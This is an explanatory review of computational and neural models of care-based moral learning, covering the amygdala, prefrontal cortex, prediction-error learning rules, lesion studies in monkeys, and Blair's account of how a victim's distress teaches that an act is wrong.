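# Computational models of moral emotion and value learning in brains and machines

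## The brain regions, the learning rules and care-based morality

Computational models of moral emotion are attempts to explain how a brain, or an artificial agent, comes to treat harming others as bad. Most of them are neural networks, and most are built on the idea that the ordinary learning system that teaches an animal which foods to eat and which places to avoid can also learn that certain acts hurt others and attach a negative value to those acts. In these models the amygdala, a group of nuclei in the temporal lobe, does much of the learning. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobe, weighs the amygdala's prediction against whatever else matters in a choice.

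A learner of this kind starts with only its own rewards and punishments, such as food and pain. If it takes a hungry neighbour's food, it gains a meal and receives no punishment from the neighbour's hunger. The puzzle is how it could come to treat the neighbour's loss as bad. Somehow the harm to the neighbour has to produce a signal inside the learner.

Part of the answer may be inborn. In *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*, the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls (2023) estimates that there are about a hundred primary reinforcers, which are things that reward or punish without any learning. Some on his list already involve other people. An infant's crying punishes its parents, and helping kin is rewarding. So a learner's own rewards need not be selfish. But a learner that dislikes crying still needs a learning rule to connect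 the cry with the act that caused it, such as hitting, before it comes to dislike the act.

### Which part of morality

The models mostly concern care-based morality, which Blair (2007) defines in *The amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex in morality and psychopathy* as moral reasoning about actions that harm others. Psychologists distinguish moral transgressions from conventional ones. A moral transgression, such as hitting someone, is wrong because of its effect on another person's rights or welfare. A conventional transgression, such as breaking a dress code, violates a custom that keeps social life orderly. Researchers can test whether a child understands the difference by asking if the act would be all right if no rule forbade it. People are less likely to permit hitting than odd clothing in that case, and Blair cites evidence that healthy children make this distinction from the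 age of 39 months.

This is a problem for any theory that says children learn only to avoid whatever adults punish. If a scolding for hitting and a scolding for wearing the wrong clothes are equally unpleasant, the child should end up with the same attitude to both acts and should think both are acceptable once the rule is lifted. Blair raises this objection to older accounts of moral upbringing that relied on punishment alone or cultural transmission alone. He also notes that when a child hits someone, caregivers draw attention to the victim, whereas when a child breaks a convention, they draw attention to the rule. The victim's reaction is therefore a good candidate for what these accounts leave out.

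Care is only one part of morality. May, Workman and colleagues, in *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment*, point out that people across cultures also moralise fairness, loyalty, sanctity and authority, which neuroscientists have largely ignored. Blair himself suspects that moral disgust depends on partly different mechanisms from care-based morality.

A moral emotion is an emotion tied to the welfare of others or to one's own wrongdoing, such as guilt, shame or sympathy. Rolls treats emotions as states that rewards and punishers produce when they arrive, stop or fail to arrive, and he suggests that guilt can arise when one stimulus predicts both a reward and a punisher. This is a start, but it doesn't explain what makes guilt a moral emotion, because it applies about as well to a dieter tempted by cake as to a thief.

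### Four regions and their connections

The amygdala links things in the world to good or bad outcomes. Rolls reports that in macaques it receives signals from the parts of the temporal cortex that identify sights and sounds, along with signals about taste, touch and pain, so signals about a cue and a painful event can converge there. The mouse study *Single-cell reconstruction reveals input patterns and pathways into corticotropin-releasing factor neurons* describes the basolateral part as the main input region and the central nucleus as the output region. Signals leaving the amygdala drive bodily responses such as freezing. *Organizational principles of amygdalar input-output neuronal circuits* maps the amygdala's connections in rodents, including fibres from the basolateral part to the medial prefrontal cortex and the nucleus accumbens.

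The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), the frontal region above the eyes, represents what an outcome is currently worth. Rolls describes a monkey that drank glucose solution until it wanted no more. A neuron in its OFC fired strongly to the taste at first and had stopped firing to it by the time the monkey refused the drink, but the neuron still responded to blackcurrant juice. Neurons in the taste cortex, one step earlier in taste processing, represent what the drink is and show no such decline.

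The vmPFC receives signals from the OFC and is more active when people choose between rewards than when they only judge their value. It is also active when people succeed in damping an emotional response, so modellers often also have it inhibit the amygdala.

Researchers disagree on where the vmPFC ends and the OFC begins, so two papers can disagree about "the vmPFC" while describing the same cortex. Rolls defines the vmPFC as area 14 and parts of area 10, and treats the OFC as a separate region that sends it input. Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023), in *Economic and social values in the brain*, call area 14 the medial OFC and include it in the vmPFC, along with neighbouring cortex on the inner surface of the brain, because imaging and lesion studies can rarely separate these areas. May and colleagues say only that the regions overlap. Jackson, Bajada and colleagues (2019), in *The Graded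 Change in Connectivity across the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, found that connections change gradually across the region, which may partly explain the disagreement.

The ventral striatum, which lies below the cortex and includes the nucleus accumbens, is central to reward learning. Choi, Ding and Haber (2017), in *Combinatorial Inputs to the Ventral Striatum from the Temporal Cortex, Frontal Cortex*, traced its incoming fibres in 17 monkeys to study how inputs from the frontal cortex, temporal cortex and amygdala combine there. Midbrain dopamine neurons also project to it, and their bursts of activity track the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected.

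The models rely heavily on the connection from the amygdala to the vmPFC, which may be weak in humans. Blair needs this connection to carry the amygdala's predictions forward, and he relies on animal research to support it. Rolls argues that the human amygdala has only weak influence on the cortex and mainly handles bodily and conditioned responses, while the OFC underlies the experience of emotion. He infers the direction of influence from time delays in brain scans and grants that only interventions could prove causation, so his objection is not conclusive. But if Rolls is right, a human version of the circuit may have to place much of the learning in the OFC.

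### Units, weights and two learning rules

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and it learns by changing the strengths, or weights, of those connections. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from other units by the weight of the connection, adds up the results and turns the sum into an activation, which it passes on. The activation is y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …), where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, and f is a fixed function, such as one that gives zero until the sum reaches a threshold.

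Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, strengthens the connection between two units that are active together. The usual rule is Δw = ε·x·y, where the change in weight is a small constant ε times the activities x and y of the two units. Suppose a "fear" unit receives a tone with weight 0.1 and a shock with weight 1, stays silent when its summed input is below 0.5, and has a maximum activation of 1. At first, the tone alone doesn't activate the unit. Five pairings of tone and shock with ε = 0.1 raise the tone's weight from 0.1 to 0.6, which is enough for the tone alone to activate it.

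But the plain rule fails when the tone is later played without the shock. The tone activates the unit, so both sides of the connection are active and the weight increases again, even though nothing bad has happened. The learner needs some way to register that its prediction was wrong.

The delta rule supplies one:

V ← V + ε(r − V)

Here V is the outcome the learner expects, r is the outcome it gets, and ε is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the prediction error. Psychologists call this rule the Rescorla-Wagner model. As Lockwood and Klein-Flügge (2020) explain in *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, the next expectation equals the current one plus the learning rate times the prediction error.

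*Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex* describes an experiment on learning from electric shocks in which r is 1 for a shock and 0 for no shock, and the prediction V starts at 0.5. If ε is 0.2, a first shock produces an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and raises V to 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. The prediction is now closer to the outcome, so a second shock produces a smaller error, 0.4, and raises V by less, to 0.68. If no shock comes on the next trial, the error is −0.68 and V falls to 0.544.

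The learning rate, ε, determines how quickly the influence of past outcomes fades. The rule can be written as V ← (1 − ε)V + εr. When it is applied repeatedly with ε = 0.9, the latest outcome has a weight of 0.9, the one before it 0.09, and older ones almost none. With ε = 0.2, the weights start at 0.2, 0.16 and 0.128, so the influence fades slowly. The rule also needs little memory, as the review *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* stresses, because the learner has to store only a single prediction. In a network, the same error changes each connection weight by ε(r − V) times its input, so only cues that were present gain or lose strength.

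None of this specifies whose outcome r measures. It can be a shock that the learner feels or something that happens to somebody else. Lockwood and Klein-Flügge describe experiments in which a participant's choices bring another person rewards or spare that person a punishment, and the participant's prediction errors concern the other person's outcome. The puzzle about the neighbour's food is about how r comes to include the neighbour's outcomes.

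### Learning about things and learning about acts

In stimulus-reinforcement learning, a stimulus comes to predict something good or bad, whatever the learner does. For example, a toddler who hears a playmate cry whenever a certain dog appears may come to dislike the dog. In response-outcome learning, the learner connects her own act with its result. If the toddler pulls the playmate's hair and hears a cry, she can learn that she caused it.

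The brain seems to handle stimulus-reinforcement learning and response-outcome learning somewhat differently. Rolls assigns the first to the amygdala and OFC, and the second to the anterior cingulate cortex, a strip on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Studies of patients with brain damage offer some support for a division, though not exactly the one Rolls proposes. Messimeris and colleagues review studies in which vmPFC damage impaired learning the value of stimuli but spared learning the value of actions, which depended on a region higher up in the medial frontal lobe. The stimulus deficit appeared inconsistently when outcomes depended on chance, and damage to both sides of the brain may be needed to produce it reliably.

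In Blair's theory, the mental representation of an act works as a stimulus, so the thought of hitting someone can acquire a bad value much as a tone can in a conditioning experiment. Blair therefore does not class moral learning as response-outcome learning, even though morality concerns what people do. His theory also covers acts that other people commit, which we condemn too. But a bad feeling about hitting does not by itself identify anything to do instead, and Blair leaves the choice of response to "other systems". Researchers who model choice also distinguish model-free learning, which stores a value for each act, from model-based learning, which works out an act's value from its predicted consequences.

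### Three things that go by the name of model

Blair's model is a verbal description of a circuit. It names the parts and how they interact, and it makes testable predictions, for example that people who respond weakly to others' distress will also distinguish less sharply between moral and conventional transgressions. But it can't show that the parts would together produce the behaviour. It contains no quantities, so nobody can use it to calculate how many cries it takes to deter a child from hitting, or how large a reward would outweigh them. Blair also notes that the circuit might explain why a person considers an act bad and avoids it, but that considering it immoral requires something more.

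In much research on human choice, a "model" is an equation fitted to people's decisions. The delta rule supplies the values of two options, A and B, and a second formula turns them into a probability of choosing A: 1/(1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B))). The number β captures how closely choices follow values. With values of 0.6 and 0.4, a β of 5 gives A a 73% chance and a β of 1 only 55%. A computer then tries many combinations of ε and β on a participant's record and keeps the one that makes that person's choices most probable. Researchers can use the result to compare people or rival equations, and to look for brain activity that rises and falls with the prediction error from trial to trial. Researchers have found in this way that the ventral striatum tracks errors about both social and non-social outcomes, as Lockwood and Klein-Flügge report.

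A good fit shows that a person behaves as if following the equation, but not that a region whose activity matches the equation is responsible for the behaviour. Messimeris and colleagues point out that vmPFC activity in scanners follows how pleasant people find a reward, yet patients with vmPFC damage still rate their winnings in a gambling task as pleasant. Fitted equations also tend to leave r unexplained, because the experimenter decides in advance which outcomes count.

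A model can also be a network that someone builds and runs. Rolls discusses one for decisions, in which two groups of simulated neurons receive the evidence for two rewards and inhibit each other until one group wins. Earlier training has strengthened the connections within each group, much as in Hebbian learning, and random firing makes the outcome vary from run to run even when the evidence stays the same. MONE, Alessio Plebe's network that learns not to take another's food, is another example. Running a network can show that its parts and learning rule are enough to produce the behaviour, which a diagram or a fitted curve cannot show. The modeller can also remove a part and see what stops working.

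A model that reproduces a behaviour may not work the way the brain does, since quite different networks can produce the same behaviour. The modeller also has to decide what goes into the reward, r. If she builds in a penalty for another's distress from the start, she can use the simulation to test how that penalty spreads to the acts that cause distress, but not to find out where the penalty came from.

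## How neural networks model learning in the amygdala

Researchers who model the amygdala disagree about what happens to a prediction once it stops coming true, and about whether the amygdala mainly stores values or mainly controls how fast the brain learns them.

### A fear that survives extinction

*A computational model of emotional learning in the amygdala* (Morén and Balkenius, 2000) presented a network with one part for the amygdala and one for the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC). A journal article, *Emotional Learning* (Balkenius and Morén, 2001), followed, and Morén's doctoral thesis, *Emotion and Learning* (2002), gives the fullest account. Morén contrasts the network, which learns from prediction errors, with an earlier sketch by Rolls and Treves, in which Hebbian learning links sights and sounds to food or pain.

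The network receives a set of stimuli, each with a strength S, and a reinforcer R. R stands for anything rewarding or punishing, and the network doesn't distinguish between the two. Each stimulus connects to an amygdala unit with weight V and to an orbitofrontal unit with weight W. The units' activities are A = S·V and O = S·W, and the output is an emotional response:

E = ΣA − ΣO

Here Σ means the sum over all the stimuli present, and E can't fall below zero. The amygdala's weights change according to

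ΔV = α·S·[R − ΣA]₊

where α is a learning rate and the brackets with a plus sign turn any negative number into zero. This is the delta rule without its downward half. If the reinforcer is larger than predicted, V grows, but if it is smaller, V stays where it is. Morén reasons that an animal pays a high price for checking whether an old danger is still dangerous, so it should keep the fear and suppress it when necessary.

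The orbitofrontal part does the suppressing. Its weights change by ΔW = β·S·R₀, where β is another learning rate and R₀ depends on whether a reinforcer arrives:

R₀ = [ΣA − R]₊ − ΣO, if there is a reinforcer

R₀ = [ΣA − ΣO]₊, if there is none

In both cases, W moves towards the level that cancels the amygdala's excess, but it can fall only when a reinforcer is present.

When a tone is followed by a shock, S and R are both 1. In Morén's simulations, α is 0.2, β is 0.4 and V starts at 0.1. The first pairing produces an error of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, which raises V by 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, to 0.28. After ten pairings, V is 0.90. W stays at zero because the amygdala's prediction never exceeds the actual shock.

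Now the tone continues but the shocks stop, a procedure that psychologists call extinction. The amygdala's error is [0 − 0.90]₊, which is zero, so V doesn't change. But W rises by 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.36 on the first trial, which cuts the response to 0.54. Each further trial removes 40% of what remains, so the response falls to 0.33, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.07. If the shocks then return, R₀ becomes −W, and W loses 40% of its value on each trial. The rounded figures are:

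| Stage | V (amygdala) | W (orbitofrontal) | E (response) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| After 5 pairings | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| After 10 pairings | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| After 5 tones without a shock | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| After 5 new pairings | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.90 |

The response takes ten pairings to reach 0.90 the first time and only five the second. Under the plain delta rule, extinction would bring V itself down towards zero, and relearning would be as slow as the original learning. Real animals also relearn faster, although Morén didn't try to match the speed of any particular experiment.

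The response can also return without any new shocks. In the full version of the model, a module for the hippocampus identifies the context, and the orbitofrontal part has a separate weight for each combination of stimulus and context, while the amygdala's weights apply in every context. Morén trained and extinguished a response to a stimulus in one location, then moved the stimulus to another. The network had learned no inhibition for the new combination, so the response came back. He mentions phobias, which often reappear after treatment, as an extreme example of how lasting such learning can be. If the brain stores an aversion to hitting in the same way, a child whose playmates don't mind being hit might come to hit more freely around them but still feel the old aversion elsewhere.

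Because the error depends on the sum of all the predictions, stimuli compete. If a tone already fully predicts a shock, a light added to the tone gains no value because there is no error left to learn from. Psychologists call this blocking, and animals show it too. It could matter for moral upbringing, because if the sight of a stern parent already fully predicts a scolding, this rule attaches no bad value to the act being scolded.

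Morén also removed parts of the network. Without the orbitofrontal part, it still acquired fears and showed blocking, but it could no longer extinguish anything. This failure was inevitable because he had built an amygdala that cannot unlearn. He compares it with the difficulty that patients with frontal damage have in a card-sorting test when the sorting rule changes, but the model's design makes any match unsurprising.

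The network's worst failure is that it learns nothing when a gap separates the tone from the shock, because each stimulus lasts a single step and has to come exactly one step before the reinforcer. It also fails at second-order conditioning, in which a light that precedes an already frightening tone becomes frightening itself. It has only one output, so it can't represent a stolen meal as both tasty and harmful. Morén admits that R "appears from nowhere", so the network doesn't explain how a victim's distress could become part of R.

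### An amygdala that drives dopamine cells

Morén compared his network with five other models of conditioning. One of them, temporal-difference learning, coped with the gap between tone and shock but couldn't reproduce the return of a response in a new context. Temporal-difference learning divides a trial into moments and gives each moment a value V, which is the reward still to come. At each moment the error is

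δ = r + V(next) − V(now)

If juice worth 1 follows a tone by a few seconds, the first prediction error occurs when the juice arrives. The moment just before the juice gains value, then the moment before that, and over many trials the error moves back to the tone. Many neuroscientists interpret the bursts of midbrain dopamine cells as this error because, like the error, the bursts appear at the cue after training.

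Researchers can test the equation by adding up the errors in a trial. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so these values cancel. If the tone also comes as a surprise, the errors add up to 1, the size of the reward. After a burst of 0.6 at the tone, the remaining errors should therefore add up to 0.4.

Mollick, Hazy and colleagues (2020), in *A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine*, review recordings of dopamine cells in which the reward came more than about four seconds after the cue. The cells developed a substantial burst at the cue but lost very little of their burst at the reward, even after extensive training. When rewards were uncertain, the bursts at the cue came to reflect the average reward, while the responses to the reward adjusted to how widely rewards varied. These findings count against the simple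 form of temporal-difference learning and suggest that the brain learns about cues and about expected rewards in separate places.

Mollick and colleagues build that separation into PVLV (pronounced "Pavlov"), a model whose first version appeared in 2007. It is named after its two systems, "primary value" and "learned value", which both use learning rules in the same family as the delta rule.

The learned-value system corresponds to the amygdala. The basolateral amygdala receives information about the cue from the cortex and about the reward from the brainstem, and learns to connect them. The central nucleus then compares the evidence that the reward is coming with the evidence that it isn't. If the balance has shifted toward reward, it triggers a burst of firing in the dopamine cells.

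The primary-value system corresponds to the ventral striatum. It learns the timing of the reward and inhibits the dopamine cells then, so an expected reward produces little or no burst. If the reward fails to arrive, signals from the ventral striatum pass through the lateral habenula, a small region deep in the brain, and make the dopamine cells pause. The burst at the cue and the inhibition at the reward have different sources, so either can change without the other.

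PVLV also needs a way to bridge the gap between cue and reward, because it doesn't pass value back from moment to moment. Mollick and colleagues assign this to the OFC, which keeps an expectation of the particular reward active from the cue onwards and clears it when the reward arrives. This would explain a puzzling finding about juice that comes early. The cells respond with a burst, as any error theory predicts, but they don't then pause at the juice's usual time. On this account, the early juice has already cleared the expectation. However, the explanation depends on how the OFC holds the expectation, which Mollick and colleagues describe but don't simulate in their 2020 model.

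Extinction in PVLV adds new learning and leaves the old association in place, much as in Morén's network, but part of the new learning happens inside the amygdala. Mollick and colleagues rely on recordings by Herry and colleagues from 2008, who found two groups of neurons in the basolateral amygdala. One group had begun to respond to a cue during fear learning. The other responded more and more as the expected outcome repeatedly failed to arrive. This is hard to reconcile with an amygdala that only adds fear while the OFC does all of the suppression, so Morén's network may produce the right behaviour but divide these functions incorrectly between the two regions.

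PVLV can also predict more, because it has separate channels for different outcomes, such as food, water, shock and nausea. One cue can therefore predict something good and something bad at once. Its dopamine bursts feed back to the amygdala as a teaching signal, so a cue that already predicts reward can give value to an earlier cue. PVLV also treats reward and punishment differently, and not just by reversing the sign. Dopamine cells largely stop responding to predicted rewards, but many keep pausing for predicted punishments. Mollick and colleagues think this makes sense, because a predicted injury still does harm and an animal should keep learning to avoid it.

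PVLV accounts for a dozen sets of conditioning findings, but it requires many parts, including opposing pathways for each kind of outcome and different effects of dopamine on different receptors. Mollick and colleagues concede that the evidence for the receptor scheme in the amygdala is circumstantial. The simulations also cover only conditioning, in which the outcome arrives whatever the animal does, so they don't model choices such as whether to steal.

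### A signal for how much to learn

In Morén's network and in PVLV, the amygdala stores what a cue predicts. In another account, it tracks the cue's associability, or how much there is still to learn about the cue. Pearce and Hall proposed in 1980 that animals pay more attention to a cue when its recent outcomes have surprised them, and so learn about it faster.

Li and colleagues combined the idea with the delta rule in 2011. Costa, Dal Monte and colleagues (2016), in *Amygdala and Ventral Striatum Make Distinct Contributions to Reinforcement Learning*, describe the hybrid, which in its usual form has two lines:

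V ← V + κ·a·(r − V)

a ← η·|r − V| + (1 − η)·a

Here a is the associability of the cue, and |r − V| is the size of the prediction error, regardless of sign. The number κ scales all learning, and η sets how quickly associability adjusts to the size of recent prediction errors. Both lines use the error from the same trial.

For example, suppose a cue has reliably predicted juice, so that V is 0.9 and a has fallen to 0.1, and that κ and η are both 0.5. If the juice suddenly stops, the first error is −0.9, but V drops by only 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045, to 0.855. Associability rises from 0.1 to 0.5. On the second trial V drops by 0.21, nearly five times as much, although the error is slightly smaller. An ordinary delta rule would take its largest step on the first trial. The hybrid learner responds more strongly to the second surprise than to the first, which is useful if single surprises are often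 flukes.

Associability has no sign, so an unexpected shock and an unexpected treat can raise it equally. An amygdala that carried only this signal could make a child pay attention to the consequences of hitting without making hitting seem bad, and some other region would have to store hitting's negative value.

Several brain-imaging studies support the account. Costa and colleagues cite experiments, including the one by Li and colleagues, in which researchers fitted the hybrid model to people's bodily responses to cues. The hybrid model fitted these responses better than the delta rule did, and associability related differently to activity in the amygdala and in the ventral striatum. Lesion studies are needed to test whether learning depends on the amygdala.

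### Reward as well as fear

Much of the early work on the amygdala concerned fear, which helps explain its reputation as the brain's fear centre. Fear experiments are quick to run. Morén notes that a rat can learn to freeze at a tone after four pairings with a shock. But experiments that use only shocks can't show how the amygdala responds to food.

Mollick and colleagues describe recordings of neurons in the basolateral amygdala that respond selectively to different cues, rewards, punishments and contexts. Many seem to represent a particular reward or punishment stably, and when the experimenter changes which cue predicts which outcome, the cues can quickly become linked to different neurons. Neurons with different preferences are mostly intermingled, although one study found a back-to-front gradient between positive and negative responses. Wassum and Izquierdo add that in reward learning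 the basolateral part and the central nucleus may work in parallel on different aspects of emotion, so PVLV's route from one to the other may not fully explain this learning. *Amygdala-cortical collaboration in reward learning and decision making* reviews how the basolateral amygdala and the OFC together form and use memories of specific rewards.

Costa and colleagues also cite an experiment in which depleting serotonin in the amygdala made marmosets less sensitive to both reward and punishment and slowed their learning. This is encouraging for models of moral learning, because a child has to learn both that comforting someone goes well and that hitting goes badly.

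### What monkeys lose without an amygdala

Costa and colleagues ran one of the most direct tests of the amygdala's role in learning from reward. They studied 11 male rhesus macaques. Four had damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain, three had damage to the ventral striatum, and four had no lesion. In each trial, a monkey chose one of two pictures by looking at it and sometimes received a drop of apple juice. The two pictures led to juice with probabilities of 80% and 20%, 70% and 30%, or 60% and 40%. The pictures swapped probabilities at an unannounced point between trials 30 and 50, and two new pictures appeared after 80 trials. In a later version, one picture always led to juice and the other never did.

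Both lesions harmed performance, and amygdala damage harmed it more in both versions. The three groups abandoned similar shares of trials, so the deficits weren't due to lower willingness to work alone. Costa and colleagues fitted a delta rule with one learning rate for rewarded choices and another for unrewarded ones. When rewards were uncertain, monkeys with either lesion learned less from a reward than the controls did, and those with amygdala damage also learned less from its absence. When rewards were certain, only the monkeys with amygdala damage had a lower learning rate. The monkeys with striatal damage made more errors than controls in that version, but they chose faster, and the difference disappeared when the researchers compared choices made at similar speeds.

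These results fit the idea that the amygdala stores the values of stimuli, and they're difficult to explain with accounts that attribute reward learning to the striatum alone. They help less in deciding between Morén's network and PVLV, because neither simulates choices like these. Costa and colleagues also mention that, in the same task, neither a drug that boosts dopamine nor one that blocks its receptors changed healthy monkeys' learning rates compared with saline. Any model that uses dopamine as its teaching signal has to explain this finding.

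Costa and colleagues fitted the hybrid model to the same choices, but the simpler delta rule fit better in all three groups and both versions of the task, after accounting for the hybrid's extra parameter. The lesions had only marginal effects on η. When rewards were certain, η was lower after amygdala damage than after striatal damage, but neither group differed reliably from controls. When rewards were uncertain, η was higher after amygdala damage than in controls. These results are weak support at best for the associability account, but they don't refute it, because bodily responses may reveal associability better than choices do, and the task wasn't designed to isolate it.

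In *Effects of Selective Neonatal Amygdala Damage on Concurrent Discrimination Learning*, Kazama and Bachevalier (2013) damaged the amygdala in five monkeys at one to two weeks of age. They tested these monkeys at four and six years, along with four that had undergone sham surgery. The lesioned monkeys were as good as the others at learning which objects hid food, perhaps because a young brain can find other ways to learn after early damage. But when the researchers made one food less desirable, the lesioned monkeys kept choosing objects associated with it. This suggests that the amygdala helps update choices when an outcome changes in value, which is different from learning that an object predicts food.

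Adult lesions don't always impair learning either. Costa and colleagues acknowledge studies in which monkeys with similar amygdala damage learned reversals normally, and others in which they did better than controls for the first few reversals. Those monkeys had trained mostly or entirely with rewards that were certain, not probabilistic. Differences in training may explain the conflict, but confirming this would require a direct comparison. The link between the amygdala and the frontal lobe also needs testing, since both Morén's network and PVLV depend on it. *Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates*, a review, reports that damage to either region impairs stimulus-reward learning, but that no known study had directly tested whether the two must interact.

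A newer analysis suggests that part of the problem is what the models leave out. *Effects of Amygdala Lesions on Object-Based Versus Action-Based Learning in Macaques* (Taswell, Costa and colleagues, 2020) examined the hypothesis that the amygdala is especially important for learning the values of objects rather than actions. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* (Woo, Costa and colleagues, 2025) examined the same distinction using monkeys' choices in two tasks. In one task, reward always depended on which picture the monkey chose. In the other, it depended on the picture in some blocks and on the side of the screen in others, and the monkeys had to discover which. The table shows how much more or less often each lesion group chose the better option than controls did, in percentage points.

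| Task | Amygdala damage | Ventral striatum damage |
|---|---|---|
| Picture always matters | −17.2 | −9.6 |
| Mixed task, picture blocks | −10.5 | −20.9 |
| Mixed task, side blocks | −7.0 | −3.7 (not significant) |

If the amygdala's only role were to store the values of pictures, damaging it shouldn't affect the side blocks. It is also unclear why amygdala damage does more harm than striatal damage in one picture task and less in the other.

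Woo and colleagues explain the pattern with a model that learns the values of pictures and sides separately, then combines them. In simplified form, the value of an option is ω × (picture value) + (1 − ω) × (side value), where ω is the weight on pictures. With a picture value of 0.8, a side value of 0.4 and an ω of 0.75, the option is worth 0.7. The weight shifts towards whichever system assigns more value to the chosen option. In healthy monkeys and those with striatal damage, the fitted ω rose during picture blocks and fell during side blocks. In monkeys with amygdala damage, it rose in both kinds of block. These monkeys could still learn something about pictures and sides, but they were bad at working out which to rely on. Striatal damage mainly weakened the influence of picture values.

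The groups contained only three to six monkeys, and Woo and colleagues inferred ω from choices rather than recording it in the amygdala. Still, Morén's network, PVLV and the associability model have nothing like ω. They learn about the stimuli they receive, without having to determine whether an outcome followed from the thing the learner chose or from the movement it made.

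## How another person's distress teaches that an act is wrong

Morén's network and PVLV learn from whatever reinforcer the modeller supplies, and neither explains why another person's pain should be one. James Blair's theory addresses this by assuming that healthy people naturally find the fear and sadness of others unpleasant. If so, a victim's distress can act as a punishment for whoever caused it, and a child can learn to avoid hurting people much as a rat learns to avoid a shock.

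### From a cry to a moral attitude

Suppose a boy hits his sister and she cries. Her cry is an unconditioned stimulus, which means that it activates his amygdala without any learning. His temporal cortex represents what he has just done, and the amygdala links that representation to her cry. The next time he thinks of hitting her, the thought alone activates the amygdala, which then sends the vmPFC an expectation of how unpleasant the result will be. The vmPFC represents that result, and other brain systems use the information to choose a different act. Blair calls the joint response of the amygdala and vmPFC an "automatic moral attitude".

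The amygdala also sends signals back to the temporal cortex, and these draw attention to whatever activated the amygdala. Blair, Marsh and colleagues, in *Neuro-cognitive Systems Involved in Morality*, use this feedback to explain why people justify moral rules by pointing to the victim. When someone looks for the source of their bad feeling, their brain represents the victim's distress more strongly than anything else in the scene.

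A parent's smack is also unpleasant, but Blair argues in *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual* that it may teach the child to fear the parent instead of the misdeed, because it usually comes some time later and only if the parent is around. The victim's distress comes immediately, whether or not an adult is watching. This argument works well for hitting, but less well for theft, because the thief has often gone by the time the owner notices the loss.

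An experiment by Judith Smetana, which Blair and colleagues describe, is good evidence that people use a victim's distress to judge that an act is morally wrong. She made up transgressions with nonsense names, so that participants could know nothing about them except their consequences. Participants treated "dool" as a moral transgression when they heard that X had done dool and made Y cry, but as a conventional one when they heard that X had done dool and the teacher had told him off. The experiment doesn't show that people got their attitude to hitting through conditioning, since a person could use distress as a clue after simply being told that hurting people is wrong.

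### How the theory changed

The first version, from 1995, included a dedicated "violence inhibition mechanism". As Blair and colleagues describe it, a sad or fearful face triggered this mechanism even if the observer saw no violence. The mechanism increased bodily arousal and attention and usually made the observer freeze. After the thought of an act had been repeatedly paired with the distress the act causes, the thought also became a trigger.

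In 2002, the philosopher Shaun Nichols objected that the mechanism couldn't account for how people reason about conventions or understand the concept of badness. He also objected that it would count far too many things as wrong. An earthquake causes great distress, so the thought of one should become very unpleasant, but nobody thinks an earthquake is immoral.

By 2006, Blair and colleagues had adopted the "integrated emotion systems" model, which replaces the dedicated mechanism with general-purpose learning. In this model, the amygdala learns from pain as well as from other people's distress, and it can also learn that an act is good when it makes someone happy. The medial OFC uses these expectations to decide whether to approach or avoid. The 2007 account assigns much the same role to the vmPFC.

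To solve the earthquake problem, they propose that people call an act wrong, and not merely bad, when they think somebody intended the harm. This requires theory of mind, the ability to represent what others believe and want. They support this distinction between bad and wrong with evidence from autism. Children with autism, who often have difficulty with theory of mind, still distinguish moral from conventional transgressions but give less weight to intentions when they judge an act.

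Drunk driving is a harder case, because a drunk driver who kills five people didn't set out to kill anyone. Blair and colleagues reply that when we imagine the driver deciding to drink, we automatically predict both the pleasure of being drunk and the distress of possible victims, and we treat both as his goals. They apply the same idea to an experiment by Joshua Knobe, in which a company chairman starts a profitable programme and doesn't care how it affects the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 85% of participants said he had harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, only 23% said he had helped it intentionally. On their account, people see the harm as a separate goal because it is bad while the profit is good, but they don't separate the benefit from the profit because both are good. They predicted that people with psychopathy would not think the chairman intended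 the harm.

Intent plausibly explains why people judge assaults and not earthquakes to be wrong, but part of that explanation lies outside the conditioning circuit. A network with only an amygdala and a vmPFC could learn negative values for both. It would need another component that represents minds to distinguish them by intent.

The most recent version, in Blair's *Emotion-based learning systems and the development of morality* (2017), adds response-outcome learning to stimulus-reinforcement learning and proposes that important parts of moral development and judgement rely on both. This could fill a gap in the 2007 account, because response-outcome learning can give value to alternatives to hitting, such as asking for a toy.

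Blair's undated chapter had already sketched how the amygdala might help with this. In the sketch, seeing a toy in a playmate's hands activates one group of units, the movement of grabbing activates another, and Hebbian learning strengthens the connections between them. The amygdala increases this strengthening if grabbing brings a reward and suppresses it if grabbing brings a punishment, such as the playmate's tears.

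### Anger and the rules of the classroom

A child who talks in class makes the teacher angry but doesn't usually make anyone sad or afraid. Blair and colleagues therefore propose a separate system for conventional rules, which they call social response reversal and place mainly in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, on the lower outer side of the frontal lobe. Seeing an angry face or expecting anger activates this system. It steers people away from acts that would anger others, especially people of higher status, and produces anger when someone else breaks a convention, especially someone of lower status. Blair and colleagues think it evolved to settle disputes over rank.

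This explains why lifting a rule changes people's judgement of one kind of act and not the other. If the teacher says that talking is allowed, the child no longer expects anger, and talking becomes acceptable. If the teacher says that hitting is allowed, the child no longer expects the teacher to be angry but still expects the victim to cry, so hitting still seems wrong. The child can tell the two acts apart using these two learned expectations, without an abstract theory of rules.

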